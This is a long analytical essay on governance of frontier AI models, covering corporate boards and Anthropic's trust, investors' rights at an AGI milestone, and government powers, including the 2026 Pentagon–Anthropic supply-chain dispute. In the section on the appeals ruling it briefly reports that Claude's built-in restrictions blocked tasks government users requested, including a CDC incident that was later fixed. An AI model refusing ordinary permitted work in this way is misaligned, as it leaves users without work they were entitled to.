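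Accounts differ on whether the dispute was about safety. Fortune describes safety concerns as part of the reported reason for the dismissal. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found instead that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. If the review is right, the episode is weak evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous model. It is much better evidence about whether a board with clear legal authority can enforce an unpopular decision. A board that cannot replace its chief executive will struggle to overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model.

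During the 2017 negotiations, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual. Six years later, Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and the staff undid the vote by threatening to leave together.

The licensing deal made that threat credible. Microsoft had computers, money and rights to OpenAI's existing models, so the staff could expect to carry on with much the same work. The AGI clause was supposed to protect the board's control when it mattered most, but the rest of the contract had weakened the board long before then.

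Supporters of governing bodies can reply that this board was badly prepared. It explained little to the staff, and it might have kept more of them on its side if it had shown evidence of a specific danger. That is plausible, but employees who own shares lose money whenever a board puts its mission ahead of profit, so their support is least certain when the model is most valuable.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

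Anthropic tried to give its trustees a firmer legal position. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. That number increased with time and the money Anthropic raised, not with the capability of its models. The last increase was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

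The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. In October 2026 the four trustees were Bernanke, the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. None of them made a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

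#### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share offering set out a board of seven.

| Seats | Who elects them | Check on that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three general directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders' company | If most founders cannot agree, their company's votes split in the same proportions as the public's |
| Three trust directors | The trust | None reported |
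| One "designated" trust director | The trust | The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice, or its removal of this director without cause, and put the matter to a staff vote |

The last row comes from 凤凰网's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, and it probably explains Mowshowitz's view that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust has a majority only if it controls all four of its seats. If the staff reject its candidate for the designated seat, or keep a director it wants to remove, it can rely on at most three of the seven directors.

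The nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust controls its board. The trust's power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust's choices.

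A vacancy can also remove the trust's majority on the board. One of the trust's four seats was empty from May 2026 until at least late October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive broke ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Directors do not have to vote with whoever elected them, but the trust had no majority in practice during those months.

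#### Who can change or override the trust

Before the offering, shareholders could change the charter's terms on the trust with 85 percent of the voting stock, or with large majorities of several separate groups of shareholders. A 2024 analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that such a change also needed approval from three-quarters of the board. Once the trust had elected most of the directors, those directors could have blocked the change.

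The trust also has a founding agreement, which Anthropic kept private for three years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders could not rule out an easier way to override the trustees. The company's lawyers had described the shareholders' amendment power as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic published the agreement as an exhibit to its October filing, according to Rijo.

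The offering reorganised the share classes behind the old voting thresholds, so those figures are no longer reliable. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' voting share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust should therefore become stronger as the founders leave.

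#### What the trust can do about a model

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions. According to more detailed accounts, the trustees can do this only indirectly, by replacing directors, who can then vote to stop a decision. No published account describes the trustees themselves as having a veto over a release.

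Under the charter that loops analysed, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a "sufficiently capable" model. That threshold is the closest thing to a capability milestone for weights in Anthropic's known governing documents. The notice gave the trust some time to act through its directors, but the transfer did not require the trust's consent. The earlier charter required five calendar days' notice for the sale of a majority of the votes. If the notice period for a model is similar, the trustees would have to understand the deal, persuade or replace directors and get a vote within a week.

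#### What Amazon and Google may do

Amazon and Google, whose shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, both sell access to its Claude models through their clouds. The exhibits that Rijo lists include financing agreements with both companies, office leases, a chip lease and pay plans, but no licence to the models, so it is less clear what else the two companies may do with the models. Microsoft, by contrast, has an announced licence to OpenAI's models through 2032.

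The public record does not show that Amazon or Google has a right to build on Claude's weights, demand an unreleased model or forbid a release. The two companies may have no rights beyond hosting the models and selling access, or terms granting such rights may be in contracts that Anthropic did not have to file or in passages that it blacked out.

Google also has influence because it can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic has redacted. Withholding a very profitable model could cause Anthropic to miss those targets, so the trust's directors would have to consider the lost investment as well as the lost sales.

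### Who decides about a release today

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards under the company's Preparedness Framework. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's thresholds, a power OpenAI confirmed in a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

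The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and can remove every director of the business. Many people sit on the boards of both. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote.

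A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before customers do, so the decision to allow internal use matters as well as the decision to release. *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It also introduces safety cases, which are written arguments, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. These rules cover the kind of in-house model that the Microsoft agreement treated separately.

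Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The board and the trust received the reports before the company went ahead. Frazier found nothing in the 2026 prospectus that explicitly requires leaving such decisions to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, and the trust fills the seats of both its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

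The chief executive thus has the main role in the decision at both companies, although the case for a governing body depends on giving that decision to people who aren't responsible for revenue. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a safeguard for extreme events, not a participant in daily decisions. This can only work if somebody recognises an extreme event in time and tells the trustees.

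### Commitments that a developer can rewrite

A governing body also needs rules to apply, and developers write their own. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. According to one critic cited in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

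A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort but will accept outside evaluators inside the company regardless. But the original promise was mainly meant to hold when keeping it became expensive. By October 2026 Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by Mowshowitz's account it was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI could help build better AI. Trustees who wanted to withhold such a system would be opposing the company's central business plan.

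A public benefit corporation can change even the purpose it must pursue. Willison (2026) compared early versions of Anthropic's charter and found that the company's stated purpose in 2021 was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed this to "the long term benefit of humanity". The new wording is arguably better suited to safety, but it is vague enough that directors could use it to defend either releasing or withholding a model.

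### Entrenchment and outside supervision

Defenders of the developer's board can answer that these are design faults. A company can write its most important commitments into its charter and make them very hard to amend. Anthropic has done this for the rule on who elects its directors, but not for the rule on when to pause. It could go further by requiring the trust's consent, instead of notice, before it transfers or releases a model above a stated level of capability. The trustees could then block the transfer or release without winning a board vote.

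Entrenchment is harmful if the guardians turn out to be wrong. Fortune compares these AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board took political positions that its owner, Unilever, could not prevent. Seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in response. The law professor Jesse Fried said that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed" however much damage they did, and called the arrangement "ill-considered". An entrenched board that misjudged a frontier model could do far more harm.

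Outside supervision is meant to deal with that problem. Evaluators who work inside the company can check whether the board is getting accurate information, and a public official with legal powers can act if directors ignore their mission. Supervision strengthens the developer's case but also changes it, because the board would then be deciding within limits that someone else enforces.

More legal authority or a supervisor might not have saved OpenAI's board in November 2023. The directors already had the legal authority they needed, and a supervisor could not have ordered 770 people to stay. A narrower contract with Microsoft would have protected the board better, if it had barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's models to continue OpenAI's work after a staff walkout. But Microsoft had invested $13 billion and would have had good reason to refuse such a term.

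## The case for investors keeping their rights past the milestone

Investors can argue that without their money there would be no powerful model for a board to protect. An investor has to commit billions of dollars before anyone knows whether a model will work. If the developer can then end the investor's rights by announcing that it has reached the milestone, the investor pays for the failures and loses the most valuable result. On this view, nobody would fund a frontier model on such terms.

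### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026 that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). GeekWire reported that he called the decision a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went without scarce machines. Microsoft was also "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and Nadella wanted to be sure that the company could use what the partnership produced.

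In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. A company that supplies the money and machines for a model but loses access to it at AGI would be in a position similar to IBM's.

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021, between its investments of 2019 and 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It targeted a return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it invested in total. If the investment could return only $92 billion or nothing, it would need about a one-in-seven chance of success to break even on average, before accounting for the years of waiting. Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero. He told the jury that the investments "worked out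 well because we took the risk", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, made a related argument on behalf of the nonprofit. He testified, according to California Insider, that the new corporate structure can attract "a broad range of investment", which makes OpenAI more likely to achieve its mission.

The main difficulty for this case is that Microsoft made all three investments while the AGI clause was in force, which shows that at least one investor will accept such terms. The record better supports the weaker claim that investors tolerate a cut-off while the milestone looks remote and resist it as it gets closer. Microsoft accepted the clause in 2019 and was asking for its removal in 2025. Public accounts also describe the clause as ending Microsoft's rights to technology but not its claim on OpenAI's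 profits, so AGI would not have wiped out the whole investment.

### Why gaps in a contract discourage investment

The economic theory behind the funders' case starts from the fact that every long contract leaves gaps. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre to suit one developer's models. Three years later the developer produces a kind of system the contract does not mention. If the developer has residual control, it can refuse to supply the system until the cloud company pays more. The data centre is worth much less to anyone else, so the cloud company will accept almost any terms better than leaving it idle. Economists call this hold-up. If the cloud company expects this to happen, it will build a smaller data centre or none, even if both sides would have gained from a large one.

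Grossman and Hart argued that residual control should go to the party whose investment matters most to the outcome. In 1990, Hart and John Moore extended the theory to groups of people who depend on the same assets, and concluded that someone indispensable to an asset should generally own it.

This theory does not automatically favour funders. A court can check whether a funder delivered the $10 billion or the number of chips specified in a contract, but a contract cannot specify that researchers will have good ideas. If the researchers' effort is both more important and harder to secure by contract, the theory favours giving control to the developer. Microsoft's best reply is that its largest contribution was to hold back its own research and reorganise its products around a technology it did not control, which was also hard to put into a contract.

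In a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, an entrepreneur has an idea but no money and cares about something besides profit, while the investor cares only about profit. The entrepreneur may sacrifice too much of the investor's money if given permanent control, while an investor with permanent control may override the entrepreneur's other aims even when they are worth more than the profit at stake. The best contract can therefore make control depend on an early sign of how the project is going. An ordinary loan does this, since the lender can take over only if the borrower stops paying.

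OpenAI's mission is a clear example of an aim besides profit. Aghion and Bolton's theory therefore gives some support to a clause that returns control to the developer after a great success, as long as the investor can still expect enough money to make the deal worthwhile.

### How much is enough

Suppose an investment costs 10 and the investor expects to earn 8 from it before the milestone. The developer has a 50 percent chance of reaching the milestone, and if it does, the investor would earn another 20 from the model, provided it still had its rights. If those rights end at the milestone, the investor expects to earn only 8 and refuses the deal. If they continue, it expects to earn 18 (8 plus half of 20) and invests.

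The contract could also let the investor keep its rights past the milestone, but only until it has received a set total.

| When the investor's rights end | Total if the milestone is not reached | Total if it is reached | Expected return on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the milestone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Once the investor has received 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Once the investor has received 15 | 8 | 15 | 11.5 |
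| Never | 8 | 28 | 18 |

The investor breaks even with a total of 12, which takes only 4 of the 20 earned after the milestone. A total of 15 gives it a reasonable profit and leaves 13 for the developer. The total needed to break even rises as success becomes less likely, reaching 18 at a 20 percent chance and all 28 at 10 percent. Below 10 percent, the deal fails even if the investor's rights never end.

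The "sufficient AGI" test of 2023 was similar, but a system only had to be *capable* of generating the investors' maximum profits. In the example, a model that could earn the investor the missing 4 would end the investor's rights before the investor had been paid. The investor would be back at 8 unless it also kept a claim on the developer's profits. What a system could earn is also hard to measure.

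The example also assumes that an investor whose rights end gets nothing afterwards. In practice it can negotiate a new licence, especially if the developer still needs its data centres. An investor that expects to get a fifth of the 20 this way will break even under the harshest clause. This may help explain why Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's computers, accepted the AGI clause for six years.

### Drug companies and their biotechnology partners

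Biotechnology has faced a similar problem for decades. A small research firm has a promising idea, and a large drug company has the money to develop it. In 1998 biotechnology firms raised $6.2 billion through partnerships with drug companies, three times what they raised from private and public share sales combined, according to *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* (2005).

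Funders have good reason to want rights over the result. In a May 1992 alliance to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, the drug company Eli Lilly got control of all marketing and the research firm Repligen of manufacturing. Lilly would have had little reason to pay if its rights had ended when regulators approved the drug. *Contractibility and Contract Design in Strategic Alliances* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2003), a study of 584 contracts, identifies another worry, that the research firm will spend the partner's money on other projects. An AI developer whose partner has no rights after AGI could likewise use the partner's computers to build a system that the partner will never receive.

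Josh Lerner and Robert Merges examined who gets control in such deals in the working paper *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (1997), which covers 200 contracts, and in *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998). They checked each contract for 25 rights, including the right to manufacture the product, to market it alone and to shelve the project. Research firms with more money kept more of these rights. The pattern held when they controlled for the year of the deal and for earlier dealings between the partners.

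Two cases in their *Supplemental Materials* illustrate the pattern. In January 1978 the drug-delivery firm ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing $2 million a month. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy rescued it in return for eight of its eleven board seats, 80 percent of the votes and the right to make any of its current or future products. ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic ran short of cash, so it sold shares to the public in May 1991. It signed an alliance that December and kept an equal role in planning its American marketing.

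Funders can point out that ALZA might have collapsed without Ciba-Geigy. But the study suggests that funders get control mainly because their partners are short of money, which does not show that their control improves the project. ALZA's researchers evaded or ignored Ciba-Geigy's instructions, and the alliance ended in November 1981. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) followed 200 agreements signed between 1980 and 1995. Those that gave most of the control to the large partner when shares were hard to sell did significantly worse than the others, and the partners were more likely to renegotiate them once markets improved.

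OpenAI's history is similar in several ways. In 2019 it needed a great deal of capital and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. It won back the right to license its technology to others once many investors wanted to fund it. The AGI clause is the exception, because OpenAI obtained it when its bargaining position was weak and gave up most of it after that position became strong.

### What venture capitalists give up after a success

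Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, offer a different comparison. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 investments, most made in the late 1990s, by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The sample came from firms the two economists already knew, so it was not random, but more than 100 venture capital firms had invested on the terms they studied.

The contracts Kaplan and Stromberg studied separate the right to money from the right to control. If a company does badly, the investors take full control. If it does very well, they keep their share of the money but give up most of their special powers. In their 2000 working paper, Kaplan and Stromberg name Aghion and Bolton's theory as one of the two that best match these findings.

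The usual mechanism is automatic conversion, which exchanges the investors' special shares for ordinary ones. It appeared in 95 percent of the financing rounds and almost always took effect when the company listed on a stock exchange, usually only if the shares listed at or above a minimum price. The median minimum was three times what the investors had paid, a return of 31 percent a year if the listing came after four years.

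This evidence weakens Microsoft's case for keeping its rights, because experienced investors routinely agree to lose control after a success. It also supports paying the investor before those rights end. When a venture capitalist gives up control at a listing, the market has just priced its shares at a large profit, whereas the 2019 AGI clause did not require Microsoft to have earned anything before it lost its rights. The economists never saw a conversion that depended on a profit or sales target, so the sufficient-AGI test was unusual as well as hard to apply.

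Microsoft can object that it is not a venture capitalist. A venture capitalist needs a return but not the company's technology, while Microsoft needed OpenAI's models to run products it had already sold to customers. That is a good argument for keeping the models already in those products, but a weaker one for receiving every later model.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI, announced on 27 February 2026, shows the terms a funder could obtain seven years after Microsoft's first deal with the company. Amazon promised $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion later. The day before the announcement, The Manila Times' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the second payment might require an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. OpenAI said only that the $35 billion would follow "when certain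 conditions are met".

Amazon's share-purchase letter, *Equity Commitment* (2026), confirms the condition about a listing. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but it would have to buy them all if OpenAI gave notice that it planned to list or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the definition of that event is redacted in the public copy of the letter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) refers to a technological milestone, so AGI is a plausible guess, but no public document confirms it.

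Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not doing "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". The hidden milestone in Amazon's deal could still be AGI, although GeekWire took the remark as a sign that it was not. Reaching the milestone would have made Amazon pay more and would not have ended the deal. Kaplan and Stromberg found a similar arrangement in almost 15 percent of the financing rounds they studied, where investors held back part of the money until the company met agreed conditions.

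Amazon paid early. Its filing of 31 July 2026 reported paying $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed, and its confidential filing in June did not oblige Amazon to pay, because the letter made payment due no earlier than five business days after a public filing. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, says the technological milestone had not been met either.

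According to the newspaper's sources, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered suing over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. If that account is right, the first investor's strong rights had become an obstacle to the next investor. People who argue for funders' rights usually overlook that exclusive rights can discourage other companies from investing, even as they persuade one to pay.

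The letter covers only the purchase of shares. A separate, unpublished collaboration agreement may determine what happens to Amazon's use of OpenAI's models if OpenAI reaches AGI.

### Whether a second holder is a check on the first

Investors can also argue that their rights protect the public. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman, at the trial, repeated the OpenAI founders' objection to one person controlling AGI. That objection can apply to a single company too. A partner with its own copy of a model can test the developer's statements about it and keep hospitals or banks running if the developer collapses. The partner's copy would also make it harder for the developer's leaders to keep a uniquely powerful system for themselves.

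A second copy is a check on hoarding, but it does nothing to stop a reckless release. Altman's "second key" would have required two parties to agree, but a full licence that survives the milestone lets each company act alone. Suppose that each has a 5 percent chance in a given year of using a model disastrously, and that their mistakes are independent. The risk is 5 percent with one holder, almost 10 percent with two that can each act alone, and 0.25 percent with two that must agree. These figures are invented, and real companies influence each other.

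The risk of theft also grows with each company that stores the weights, because each adds buildings, staff and suppliers through which a copy can leak. A partner with excellent security might lower the risk if it stored the weights instead of the developer, but not if both stored them.

A partner may also be a competitor. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and also develops its own models. Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI by itself since October 2025, and Nadella's email about IBM suggests that Microsoft wanted the ability to build such systems as well as a financial return. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and that it will later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. If OpenAI's board stopped work at a milestone because the next step looked dangerous, a partner that had the weights and people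 who knew the methods could continue, and the board might then decide that stopping was pointless.

Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders. He also said that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to RCPmag (2026). But a company that has the right to run and build on a model can make many of the important decisions about it without controlling its developer. Microsoft also had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its sales of the technology. After Altman's dismissal in 2023, Nadella objected to two possible OpenAI directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested later joined the board, though Nadella said that OpenAI could have ignored him.

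Nadella answered that the partnership had benefited the public by creating "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". Under cross-examination he said he was not aware of any full-time employees at that nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made. His better argument is that Microsoft's money brought useful products to millions of people. But doing that does not oblige a company to put the public first when a dangerous model is also profitable.

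Most of these objections are to the investor holding the weights, but an investor can earn a return without holding them. In the worked example, the investor needed 4 of the 20 earned after the milestone. The developer could pay that as a share of revenue and keep the new model to itself, while the investor kept older models for the products that depend on them. Microsoft would probably have asked a high price for such a deal, because a rival with access to the newest model could soon make those products obsolete.

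## The case for a government right to step in

A developer's board and investors don't answer to the people outside the company who would suffer if a model helped someone build a weapon or shut down a power grid. Governments already control nuclear material and decide when to go to war, and voters can remove them. On this view, governments should also decide what happens to a model with military or catastrophic potential, regardless of what the developer and investors have agreed.

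### Use, block, inspect or own

People who share this view want different powers for the state. One is a right to use a model, which would let the government run it on terms the developer cannot refuse. US defense secretary Pete Hegseth demanded this in February 2026, when he called for "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful military purpose.

A government right to block a release leaves the weights with the developer. Sam Altman asked for a similar power in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw those licences. Senator Adam Schiff has since proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release.

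A right to inspect lets government evaluators test a model before the public sees it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply their weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

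Public ownership is the most extensive form of intervention. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence, with companies working much as defence contractors do, and he largely supported the idea. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international version in which only a consortium of states could build the most advanced systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want a milder version, in which a publicly built model competes with private ones but the government does not take over their weights.

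The stronger kind of right has a precedent. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and it did not allow private ownership of the material until 1964. But the government had built the atomic bomb itself, whereas it would have to take over frontier models from the private companies that made them. American law mostly gives the state narrower claims on private technology, such as march-in rights under the Bayh-Dole Act and export controls.

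### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to obtain a right of use from Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California recounted the events in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks without a human decision. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

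That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two main reasons. He said Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also said AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent the harm. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

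The department's main reason was that a supplier should not hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably refuse to rely on a phone call to a company in the middle of an operation.

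On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months.

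Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It was the first time the government had designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The same day, The Washington Post reported that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran, according to Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*.

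Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. As long as several developers have comparable models, the government can get most of what a legal right to use them would provide by buying from a company that accepts its terms. A legal right would matter more if one developer were well ahead of the rest.

### What the Defense Production Act could have done

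Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The government pays for what it receives. The Act also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a developer to remove its limits. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without the two limits.

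The government's best answer would have been that it was asking for the same product. Lin found that the limits on the department's use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the order would have changed the terms of sale but not the weights. That argument would not work for a refusal Anthropic had trained into the model, because removing the refusal would require new training, and the government would be ordering the company to make something it had chosen not to make.

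President Joe Biden had already used the same Act for a very different purpose. His October 2023 executive order relied on the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report on their safety tests, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026 because the department had relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. The statutes are similar, but they differ importantly in whose actions they cover. The 2010 statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

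On 26 March Lin suspended the government's measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company did not fit the older statute's definition and that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the administration. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. In court the department dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin saw no sign that the government really feared sabotage, since it had just threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and was still seeking the company's help with Mythos, a newer model.

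In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September, they ruled 2–1 for the Department of War.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied partly on Claude's built-in restrictions, which had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin recorded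 that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same events. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that the refusal must have caused the designation, because Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and the department kept giving it work until it rejected a contract term. Lin also noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and that the department didn't mention a supply chain risk until after the argument became public. Her reading better explains the severity of the response, because a buyer that dislikes a term can stop buying without forbidding thousands of other companies from dealing with the seller.

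Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objected that the majority took the meaning of key terms from a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading could apply widely, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as evidence that a supplier may manipulate its product, the government could cite a safeguard as a reason to exclude the company that built it.

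Both rulings can stand because they concern different powers. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin rejected the wider ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic and the orders that most of the agencies had issued to carry out Trump's directive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would agree because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

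Neither court decided whether the state may take a model or order a developer to supply one. The government acted as a customer with unusual powers to punish a supplier, and those powers are much narrower than the right Hegseth had demanded.

### Three bills and a voluntary accord

The main proposals in Congress focus on restricting frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December 2026.

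| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely effect on a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block it if it judged the model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release | The developer would have to wait for permission |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Officials could learn of the model while only staff were using it |

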